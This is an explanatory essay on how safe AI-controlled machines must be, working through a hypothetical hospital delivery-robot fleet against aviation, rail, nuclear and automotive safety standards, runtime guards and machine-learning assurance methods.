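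The injury value probably understates the benefit. HSE bases it on workers and their days of absence, but a patient who breaks a hip may never walk unaided again, even if they miss no work. HSE's older list, from 2003, valued a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200, ten times as much as a serious injury with full recovery. However, a more sensitive robot may stop more often, sometimes in front of a fire exit, and HSE would subtract any such added risk from the benefit.

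Comparisons of this kind are least reliable when the harm is severe and very rare. HSE's worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, eliminating the risk of an explosion for 25 years is worth only £9,283, or about £93,000 after applying a factor of ten. This value depends heavily on the estimated frequency, which is what engineers know least about when the cause is a neural network's misjudgement.

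### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers must meet a much lower limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for the probability of any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance on the rule, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

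British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all its system failures together should cause at most one severe accident in ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one in a billion flight hours. European regulators conceded in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis* that they had assumed the figure of one hundred "arbitrarily".

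The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition, and the FAA warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate. A design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a low calculated probability doesn't help if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

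The failure rate of one in a billion applies to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as a pump that wears out at a known rate. The European guidance excluded software because nobody could count the errors left in a program after testing. Developers have to control those errors through a disciplined development process instead. When a network mistakes a patient under a blanket for clear floor, the failure is more like a software error than a worn pump. Requiring a rate of one in a billion from the network itself would therefore be stricter than the standard for aviation software.

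The hospital can still copy the method by dividing its target equally among the five hazards it has identified, allowing one serious injury per five million robot-hours from each. Equal shares would be as arbitrary as Concorde's, and they would suit the blocked fire exit badly, since that hazard might hurt no one for decades and then kill several people in one night. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is more useful here. If only the vision network stops a robot from driving over a patient, one misjudgement by the network is enough to harm someone.

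### No worse than the system it replaces

Railway engineers can avoid choosing a numerical safety target by comparing a new system with an existing one. The French call this principle GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). Global Railway Review describes it as one way to accept a risk, and says the risk is estimated explicitly when the other ways don't work. The IEC's international railway standard also includes comparison with a reference system among its acceptance principles.

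France has extended the idea to automated vehicles. Its technical service for guided transport, STRMTG, has had guidance on the principle since 2006, and its *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) updates that guidance for public transport such as trams and metros. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) covers automated road passenger transport, where French law requires operators to demonstrate equivalence.

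For the hospital, the existing system is porters pushing trolleys. Suppose their work causes 0.5 serious injuries a year. Robots that met the target would cause 0.2 while making the same deliveries, so they would pass. The comparison has to cover the same deliveries, not the same hours, because a robot that took twice as long per delivery could match the porters' hourly injury rate and still injure twice as many people.

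A fair comparison also has to include everything the old system did. For example, a porter who finds a patient on the floor calls for help, while a robot might only steer around the patient. A new system can also be better overall but worse on one particular hazard, which makes the comparison harder.

### The car standards, which have no number

The main car standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". As Koopman and Widen explain, ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable when people would judge it unacceptable in context according to "valid societal moral concepts". ISO 21448 uses the same definition. Neither standard specifies an acceptable rate of injuries or deaths.

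In practice, engineers judge each hazard separately by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it, though the last makes little sense when there is no driver. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. In the hospital, five hazards that each caused 0.1 serious injuries a year might all look reasonable, but together they would injure as many people as the porters do. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks but leaves the writer of the safety case to decide what total is acceptable.

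American regulators also use "absence of unreasonable risk" when they order recalls, and they look for a specific defect or pattern. This works well for a fault such as a steering wheel that comes off, but poorly for driving that is mediocre in general. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a car can have the worst crash record on the market and escape a recall if nobody can identify a cause. Koopman, who wrote the paper, imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, but there might be no particular fault to justify a recall.

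### Which human driver?

The automated vehicle industry uses a criterion called positive risk balance, which means that automated vehicles cause no more harm overall than vehicles with human drivers. Koopman and Widen associate the criterion with a 2017 report by the German government's ethics commission. That report also proposed other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash, but the industry usually focuses on the balance of harms when it discusses safety.

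Whether an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers the comparison includes. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, attributes 28 per cent of American road deaths to driving under the influence. Deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between states, and a 60-year-old driver is about three and a half times safer than a 16-year-old. The average car is around 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. A new robotaxi on good, slow roads in fine weather could therefore have a lower death rate than the national average without driving especially well.

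The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving uses a stricter comparison, requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. This excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, but nobody has collected crash statistics specifically for competent and careful drivers.

Regulators have not settled how to measure this driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the rule that treats the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, taking account of national differences. They could compare their system with a reference driver, examine its behaviour directly, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better than another. Britain had put forward a similar explanation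 on 31 May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The choice of method can reverse the result. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s when a child steps out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead. With the braking assumed earlier, the robot hits the child at about 0.9 m/s. A reference porter, assumed to react in 0.75 seconds and then brake equally hard, would hit the child at 1.2 m/s, so the robot does better. But a careful porter would have slowed down before passing the doorway. At 0.8 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, the porter could stop in 0.92 m without hitting the child.

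Koopman objects that a model proposed by Waymo assesses a driver's response only once a conflict is directly observable. Koopman would also ask whether the vehicle had already slowed for its surroundings, as a good driver does near a chaotic crowd. That is harder to score because somebody has to decide how much caution each place deserves, but a benchmark that omits it leaves out much of what "careful" means. If manufacturers may set the level of caution themselves, two of them could apply the same rule to the robot in the doorway and one could pass it while the other fails it.

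### When a lower average is not enough

Even a good benchmark for average safety doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths while doubling deaths among pedestrians. In Koopman's own, more extreme thought experiment, yearly American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example to show that people mean more by safety than a lower total.

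Of 74 robotaxi incidents that the San Francisco fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but they also note that the district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency responders, which could explain much of the cluster. A manufacturer also recalled cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. An excellent driving record doesn't entitle a human driver to run a red light, and Koopman and Widen argue that the rolling-stop policy would look unreasonable even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions, because the manufacturer would have automated a breach of traffic law.

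They therefore propose to redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which is a lower average. Doing very well on the average can't compensate for failing another constraint. Their definition of risk also covers patterns of losses, so a series of minor incidents affecting the same group can matter more than any one of them. Koopman uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for a design that is adequate on every count but not meant to be perfect on any.

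Replacing the hospital's porters with robots would also transfer risk. Suppose that 0.4 of the 0.5 serious injuries a year caused by portering happen to the porters themselves, mostly damaged backs and crushed feet, and 0.1 to patients, visitors and other staff. The robots would cause 0.2 a year, all to patients, visitors and other staff. Total injuries would fall by 60 per cent, but the risk to those people would double, and many of them are frail and never agreed to it.

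HSE's inspectors would subtract the added risk to patients from the benefit to porters and still find that the robots had a net benefit. Koopman would reject the robots until the hospital had dealt with the transfer of risk from porters to patients. Koopman seems right to treat that transfer as a separate question, since subtraction can justify any amount of harm to patients if the porters benefit enough. HSE's limits on individual risk offer some protection against this, but they are so high that the risk to patients could double without reaching them.

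| Constraint | The hospital's version (all figures assumed) |
|---|---|
| Lower total harm | At most 0.2 serious injuries a year, against 0.5 with porters |
| No transfer of risk | At most 0.1 a year among patients, visitors and other staff |
| No cluster of risk | No ward with more than twice the fleet's average rate of contacts |
| No negligent behaviour | After a contact, no movement until somebody or something has located the person |
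| No obstruction of emergencies | Every fire exit clear within 30 seconds of an alarm |

The original target meets the criterion in the first row but not the second. With the extra sensor, the robots would cause 0.1 serious injuries a year and meet both criteria, so spending the £20,000 would benefit the hospital more than the ALARP calculation showed.

Constraints also have a weakness. People belong to many groups, such as wheelchair users, children and night cleaners, and if the hospital examines enough of them, one will show a higher risk by chance. The hospital needs to name the groups in advance and say how large an increase would violate the constraint. Koopman also wants the affected people to have a say in setting the thresholds, which is fair but may give each group a veto. In much of the essay, Koopman predicts how the press and public will react, but the case for the patients rests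 on why an outcome would be wrong, which public anger doesn't explain.

A yearly count can also rise because people use the system more. Koopman worries that cheap robotaxis will draw passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If cheap deliveries led the wards to order twice as many, the robots' rate could stay at one serious injury per million hours while the yearly count rose to 0.4.

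### What delay costs

Supporters of automated driving reply that every extra condition delays a technology that saves lives. Koopman reports that some go further and accuse critics of, in effect, killing people. The accusation is overheated, but the arithmetic behind it deserves an answer. In Koopman's thought experiment, automated cars save 30,000 lives a year, so each month spent meeting other constraints means 2,500 more deaths.

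That figure applies only if the choice is between releasing the cars everywhere and keeping them all off the road. Clustered deaths often have a common cause, which makes them easier to prevent than the same number of scattered deaths. In the thought experiment, an operator could keep the cars out of school zones until engineers had fixed the fault with red lights. This would keep the children safe and deliver nearly all the benefit immediately. The argument from delay is stronger against a constraint that takes years to satisfy and prevents little harm, such as a demand for near-perfection before any release.

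For the hospital, each month of delay adds 0.025 expected serious injuries, the difference between using porters and using robots. If the sensor takes three months to fit, waiting for it adds 0.075 expected injuries, and the sensor then prevents 0.1 a year. If the maker can install it only before the robots enter service, the injuries it prevents will offset those added by the wait within nine months of service.

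If technicians can fit the sensor later, starting at once means fewer injuries in total, but patients, visitors and other staff face twice their previous risk for those three months. The managers could start with the basement routes between the stores and the kitchens, where patients rarely go, and add the wards once the sensor is fitted. This would spare the porters some of the heaviest pushing straight away.

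All of this assumes that the robots will meet the target. If their true rate were 0.6 serious injuries a year, they would be worse than the porters, and each month of delay would prevent harm. At such low rates, the hospital could run the fleet for years before it could tell from its injury records whether the robots were meeting the target or injuring people at the higher rate. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the new system is safer.

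## Designing the equipment so that less depends on the AI

The hospital needs a design that can meet its target of one serious injury per million robot-hours. The maker could improve the vision network until it almost never misses a person, and then prove it. Or the maker could build the robot so that a miss rarely hurts anybody. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers often try to prove an AI safe when they only need to use it safely. In their example, a car has AI in its cruise control and a separate function that prevents collisions. If the AI performs badly, it triggers that function more often, which makes the car unreliable but not dangerous.

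The simplest way to depend less on the AI is to make its mistakes less harmful. At 0.3 m/s a loaded robot has about 5 joules of kinetic energy instead of 135, and a skirt that almost touches the floor stops it from running over a hand. But a robot that always moved this slowly would take more than three minutes to travel 60 m of corridor, which is too slow for the wards' deliveries. The robots will therefore sometimes move fast enough to injure someone, and something has to stop them when the network is wrong.

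### Understanding the critical parts almost completely

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, begins its case for safe use with the traditional approach to building critical systems. Under that approach, the people who develop and assess a system must understand almost completely how it works, what hazards it creates and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a large neural network as well as an engineer can understand a lift's door switch, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the scenes the network may meet.

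Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) treats the neural network as an untrusted black box and relies on a guard, a simpler component that watches what the machine is doing and steps in when necessary. A guard can be simple because it needs much less information than the controller does. The paper compares the guard's task to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Reactor protection similarly uses a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. For a hospital robot, the equivalent measurements are its speed and its distance to the nearest object.

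Nuclear regulators largely agree. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, finds no current method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. It suggests that conventional systems could limit the AI's outputs to a safe range, so that trust depends on the whole system rather than on the AI.

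Some researchers hope to prove the AI safe. "Guaranteed safe AI" combines a formal statement of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks the AI's behaviour against both. Bloomfield and Rushby see it as an exception to the weak methods they find elsewhere in AI, but they find only three of the eight steps of critical-systems engineering in it. It doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis or checking that the safety requirements are the right ones, which they consider among the hardest steps. For example, a proof that a robot never touches a person doesn't rule out the robot tearing out a patient's drip line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible.

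For now, Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger argument, but guards have a similar weakness because they protect only against hazards that somebody thought of. Another drawback of guards, which Winther and Fredriksen point out, is that a monitor that checks an AI's outputs will reject any output it can't approve, even one better than the conventional choice.

### A second way to shut down a reactor

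The nuclear industry has the longest experience of using several safeguards rather than relying on one, an approach it calls defence in depth. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) divides this approach into five levels. Good design and construction should prevent abnormal operation. If something goes wrong, control systems should bring the plant back to normal, and if they can't, protection systems should shut it down and cool it. Further measures limit the damage from a severe accident, and emergency plans limit the harm from any radioactive release.

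In most plants, the protection system has several identical channels, so that it still works when one channel breaks. Identical channels don't help if they all contain the same software error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats safeguards that the designers had assumed were independent. Some plants therefore have a second protection system of a different design, and the IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes several.

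At Sizewell B in England, the primary protection system runs on computers. The secondary system uses simple electronics and magnetic logic, which British reactors had used for years. The two systems came from different companies and have separate sensors and power supplies. Where feasible, they detect the same fault by measuring different things. The strongest reliability claim for any of the secondary system's safety functions is about one failure in 10,000 demands.

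Canadian CANDU reactors also have two shutdown systems that work by different physical methods. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. At the Darlington plant both systems are computerised, but separate teams wrote the software in different programming languages for different processors. Each system must be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, and both at once for less than a millionth. The combined figure is the product of the separate ones, so it holds only if the systems fail independently.

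The IAEA warns that diversity makes a plant more complex, increases the risk of unnecessary shutdowns and complicates the operating procedures, which gives people more chances to make mistakes. Diversity also doesn't protect against every shared cause of failure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering, cites operating experience in which software faults common to identical copies were the dominant concern in digital nuclear controls. But the IAEA report cites a study in which other causes dominated the potential common-cause events, particularly human performance and how plants managed equipment over its life. Sometimes engineers had misunderstood what the plant needed, and that kind of mistake can defeat even two systems of different design.

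The hospital should worry about a single cause making many robots fail together, or disabling both a robot's camera and its backup sensor. Its fifty robots run identical copies of the network, so if a supplier changes the colour of the blankets, all fifty may start missing the same patients on the same day. A technician who uses the wrong cleaning fluid on a camera may also use it on the backup sensor.

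### Handing over to a simpler controller

A reactor's protection system only has to shut the plant down, but many machines need a backup that can keep controlling them, at least for a while. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on critical equipment. The architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that can halt the machine or keep it steady, and a monitor that switches control between them.

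The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while there is still time to prevent an accident. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s half a metre from a patient hasn't hit anybody, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe, and the monitor switches before the machine leaves that set. If they define the set too cautiously, the monitor will repeatedly take control from an AI that was doing nothing wrong.

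Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by choosing among several simple controllers according to the circumstances. Their design kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had been trained to imitate examples. However, the task was to follow a path, and a robot can measure its distance from a path more easily than it can find a patient under a blanket.

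A monitor can also adjust the AI's command instead of rejecting it, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s when only 1 m/s is safe, the monitor sends 1 m/s to the wheels. This is gentler than switching controllers, but Jäger and colleagues note that such monitors must solve an optimisation problem while the machine is moving and can make the commands fluctuate rapidly.

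Aviation has a standard for this kind of design. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is safe. It covers functions that developers didn't build to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The earlier edition's title mentioned only unmanned aircraft, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' account of the revision.

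When a machine relies on runtime assurance and has no separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that the monitor will hand over control in time, that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with that controller. Whether anyone can show this depends largely on how quickly the machine can become unsafe.

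### An AI in charge of cooling

Problems in a cooling plant develop slowly, which makes it a good place to let an AI take control. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a learned controller that was running the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes the controller took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It then chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' safety limits.

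DeepMind limited the controller with several safeguards. The software discarded low-confidence actions. The plant's local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules. DeepMind also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for reliability.

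DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after some months, as the system gathered more data. These are the developer's own figures. They show that an AI inside tight limits can still be useful, but they don't measure how often the safeguards had to act. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues reported more modest savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in later live trials at two other sites. The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR went further in 2022 by letting a learned controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. ENEOS Materials, which took over that part of JSR's business, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

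### How much room a robot needs

A hospital robot can get into trouble in about a second. The standards for industrial robots that work near people deal with this through speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for such robots, adds together how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels before it brakes, and how far it travels while braking:

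separation = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the maker fits each robot with a safety laser scanner that has its own connection to the brakes. Assume that the scanner reacts faster than the planner, in 0.2 seconds, and brakes harder, at 1.5 m/s², and that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot travels before braking | Robot travels while braking | Separation needed |
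|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.92 m | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 2.97 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.39 m | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 1.92 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.06 m | 0.03 m | 0.73 m |

The robot therefore needs about 3.0 m at top speed and about 0.7 m at a crawl. Engineers then add margins for sensor measurement error and for how far an arm can reach past the beam before the sensor detects it. With the half-second delay and gentler braking assumed earlier for the planner, the robot would need about 5.1 m at top speed.

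These distances also determine when a Simplex monitor should act. If the nearest person is 1.92 m away, the monitor can let the planner drive at up to 1 m/s. The hospital's narrowest permitted corridor is 2.4 m wide, so a robot can never pass anyone there at top speed. A robot moving along one wall at 0.3 m/s leaves enough room for a person to walk past, but barely enough for a bed, assuming the robot is 0.6 m wide.

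The result depends on the calculation's assumptions about people. A child running at 3 m/s would increase the distance at top speed to about 4.7 m. The calculation also assumes that the scanner can see the person from that far away, but a wall can block its view. If a child steps out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead and stands still, the robot now stops in 1.05 m and misses the child. If the child keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they collide while the robot is still moving at about 1 m/s. The robot therefore has to slow down before it reaches the doorway, which it can do without AI by following a speed limit marked on its map.

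### When the guard has to recognise people

The main objection to relying on guards is that a guard that must recognise people may need the same kind of AI as the system it guards. The laser scanner partly avoids this problem because it measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so it stops the robot for a patient or a laundry bag without telling them apart.

Stopping for everything works less well on a road than in a hospital corridor, where an unnecessary stop usually delays the machine by a few seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) considers a simple emergency braking system that uses radar. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it may brake hard for no good reason, for example when the car was already going to steer round the obstacle, and another car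 may then hit it from behind.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main AI and the emergency brake. Suppose the main AI identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A second AI, with a simpler model of the scene, might treat it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake never has to act. Nobody has to prove that this second AI is safe, because its job is to reduce the number of emergencies.

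The emergency layer still can't detect some hazards. A scanner whose beam sweeps 20 cm above the floor (assumed) may pass over a patient's outstretched arm or miss a thin drip line. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so a guard may have to use AI that differs from the main system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share. Two networks trained on pictures from the same wards could easily both miss a pale blanket on a pale floor. A heat camera might do better because it relies on a different physical signal, though it could also fail if the blanket is thick.

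The objection therefore succeeds for some hazards and fails for others, so the hospital has to check them one by one.

| Hazard | Protection that doesn't need to recognise people | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moving towards a patient on the floor | Laser scanner, plus the extra sensor near the floor | Limbs below or between the beams |
| Moving into a trailing drip line | Smooth front with nothing to catch the line; no robots in bays with drip stands | A line stretched across a corridor |
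| Moving while a person is against or under the robot | Contact strip that locks the wheels until staff release them | Contact too light for the strip to register |
| Being too close to a walking person to stop | Scanner and separation distances | People who step out from behind something |
| Blocking a fire exit | None from the scanner, which may hold the robot there | Nearly all of it |

Changing the robot's shape and route deals with the drip line better than adding a second network would. If a hazard can be handled only by recognizing it, the hospital still needs evidence about the learned component itself.

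### The person watching the screens

Companies often reply that a human supervisor can take over if the AI fails. The supervisor is then a safeguard and, like any other safeguard, has a failure rate and a response time.

People respond too slowly to step in during many emergencies. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds (*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019). In that time a hospital robot at top speed travels about 4 m, which is more than the separation distance. Response times also vary widely. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take back control with no emergency, some needed about 2 seconds and others more than 25. Unlike these drivers, who were already at the wheel, the hospital's remote staff would first have to work out which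 of fifty robots was in trouble.

People are also bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and made a double jump twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. If we assume each robot makes one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours, the hospital's supervisors would have to catch one only every couple of days across the whole fleet. The three nuclear regulators describe how a system that usually works well can make its operator complacent, until the person is "no longer an effective backup".

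In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while the test software was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigators, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. One crash can't establish how often safety drivers fail, but in this case Uber relied on the driver after disabling a braking system that would probably have prevented the collision.

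Supervisors are more useful when they have minutes to decide. Engineers in the chemical industry commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm and plenty of time will fail to act correctly about one time in ten. The hospital could reasonably rely on remote staff to free a stuck robot or withdraw robots from a crowded ward, but it shouldn't count them as protection against a collision.

### Where the robot may stop

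Nearly all these safeguards end by stopping the machine, which isn't always safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air. A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue. The hospital's robots can do harm if they stop in a lift doorway or a fire exit.

The separation rule makes it harder to clear the fire exit. When the alarm sounds, people crowd round a robot that has stopped in the exit, and the scanner keeps it from moving while anyone is within about 0.7 m, but the hospital requires every exit to be clear within 30 seconds. If the maker lets the alarm override the scanner, the robot may drive into the crowd.

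A better solution is to keep the robot from stopping at fire exits and lift doors. Drivers in many countries may not enter a marked junction unless they can see a clear way out, and the maker can give the robot the same rule. This won't prevent every blockage, because somebody may step in front of the robot halfway through. Staff therefore need a handle that releases the brakes so that they can push the robot aside. The brakes should lock if the power fails on a slope, so the handle has to work without power.

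The safe fallback state depends on where the robot is and who is near it. In an open corridor, it can stop at the side. After touching someone, it should stay where it is, even in a doorway, until a staff member has checked where the person is. Engineers have to decide each case in advance because a simple guard can't compare the dangers.

### Multiplying the two layers

Suppose the planner makes one dangerous motion per 1,000 robot-hours, and the scanner fails to stop the robot in one of every 1,000 of these motions. If the failures are independent, a dangerous motion goes unstopped once per million robot-hours (1,000 × 1,000). On the cautious assumption that every unstopped motion seriously injures somebody, the robots only just meet their target.

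The calculation is the same as for the two CANDU shutdown systems. Adding a guard is appealing because neither layer has to be nearly as reliable as the two together. Across the fleet, the planner would make 200 dangerous motions a year, and the scanner would stop all but 0.2 of them on average. The hospital would still need the extra sensor near the floor to meet its stricter limit of 0.1 a year for patients, visitors and other staff.

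Now suppose that in 1 per cent of dangerous motions, whatever causes the planner's error also makes the scanner fail. The cause might be steam from the kitchens, or a patient's arm that the network misses and the beam passes over. In the other 99 per cent, the scanner still fails once in 1,000 demands, so its overall chance of failure is 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.011. The robots would then cause about 11 serious injuries per million hours, eleven times the target. That is 2.2 a year, compared with 0.5 for the porters they replaced.

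A better scanner would hardly help. If it failed only once in 10,000 demands outside the shared blind spot, the rate would fall from 11 per million hours to about 10. To keep the rate within about 10 per cent of the target, the hospital would have to reduce the shared cases from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Engineers often assume that 1 to 10 per cent of failures in paired sensors in electronic safety systems have a shared cause, so 1 per cent is not a pessimistic guess.

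The hospital also cannot assume that the safeguards are independent just because they look different. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that diverse designs improve reliability, but that the improvement is very hard to quantify in a particular case. A separate problem is whether trials could detect a blind spot that the safeguards share in 1 per cent of cases. The engineers can still look for shared causes of failure in the design. For example, the planner and the scanner rely on the same brakes and tyres, so a wet floor can make both fail even when both have detected the patient.

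The demand rate, which is how often the safety systems have to act, also needs monitoring. The nuclear regulators describe an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, so the turbine trips more often. Each trip may require the reactor's safety systems to act. In the hospital, a software update that sped up meal delivery but doubled the planner's dangerous motions would double the injuries, even with no change to the scanner.

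## Gathering evidence about the learned component

In its calculations, the hospital assumes that the planner makes one dangerous motion per 1,000 robot-hours. Most of these motions happen when the vision network fails to detect a person, so the safety case needs evidence about the network as well as the scanner.

### Why there is nothing to trace

Engineers gather evidence about conventional software by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that run those lines. For example, a requirement might be to cut power to a lift's motor within 0.1 seconds of a door opening. Engineers also trace each line of code back to a requirement, because a line that serves no requirement may make the program do something nobody wanted.

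A neural network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and it would be the same if the network recognised sheep instead of people. Processing one picture runs nearly all of this code, so a single test gives nearly full line coverage. The network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers. Most of them affect every output, so nobody can identify the ones that make the network report a patient on the floor. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process. The evidence therefore has to come from how developers specified the task, chose the data, and trained and tested the network.

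### Turning "detect people" into a requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for collecting this evidence. It has six stages: deciding what the network is responsible for, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the network, verifying it, and deploying it in the machine. If a stage fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator.

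In one AMLAS example, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Developers turn this into requirements that a network can pass or fail. The network must place a specified feature within five pixels of its true position and detect people with at least 0.93 accuracy, whatever their pose and in all the lighting the car will meet. The 0.93 figure is only an illustration, and AMLAS does not specify how much accuracy is enough.

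The hospital can calculate its own figure. Suppose that once every five hours, each robot meets somebody who is in its path and doesn't move away. That makes 200 encounters per 1,000 hours, so if every miss leads to a dangerous motion, the network may miss only one person in 200, which means a detection rate of 99.5 per cent. Without the scanner, the limit would be one miss in 200,000. Hawkins and colleagues allow other safeguards to lower the performance required of the learned component in this way.

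The requirement also has to define a detection. At top speed, the planner needs about 1.9 m to stop for a person lying still and about 5.1 m for one walking towards the robot, so a detection counts only if it comes before the robot is that close. The maker then names the people it covers:

- adults standing or walking
- wheelchair users, seen from any side and moving in any direction
- children from 0.7 m tall, including crouching ones
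- people lying down in any position, with or without a blanket

The maker runs 10,000 test encounters, in roughly the proportions that the robots will meet in service. All the figures are assumed.

| Group | Encounters | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults standing or walking | 9,200 | 18 | 99.8% |
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 10 | 98.0% |
| Children | 280 | 14 | 95.0% |
| People lying down | 20 | 8 | 60.0% |
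| Everyone | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |

The network meets the requirement on average, but it misses two in five of the people lying on the floor. If it missed all of them, the average would still be 99.4 per cent. Halving the misses among walking adults would raise the average more than finding everyone on the floor, because it would remove nine misses instead of eight.

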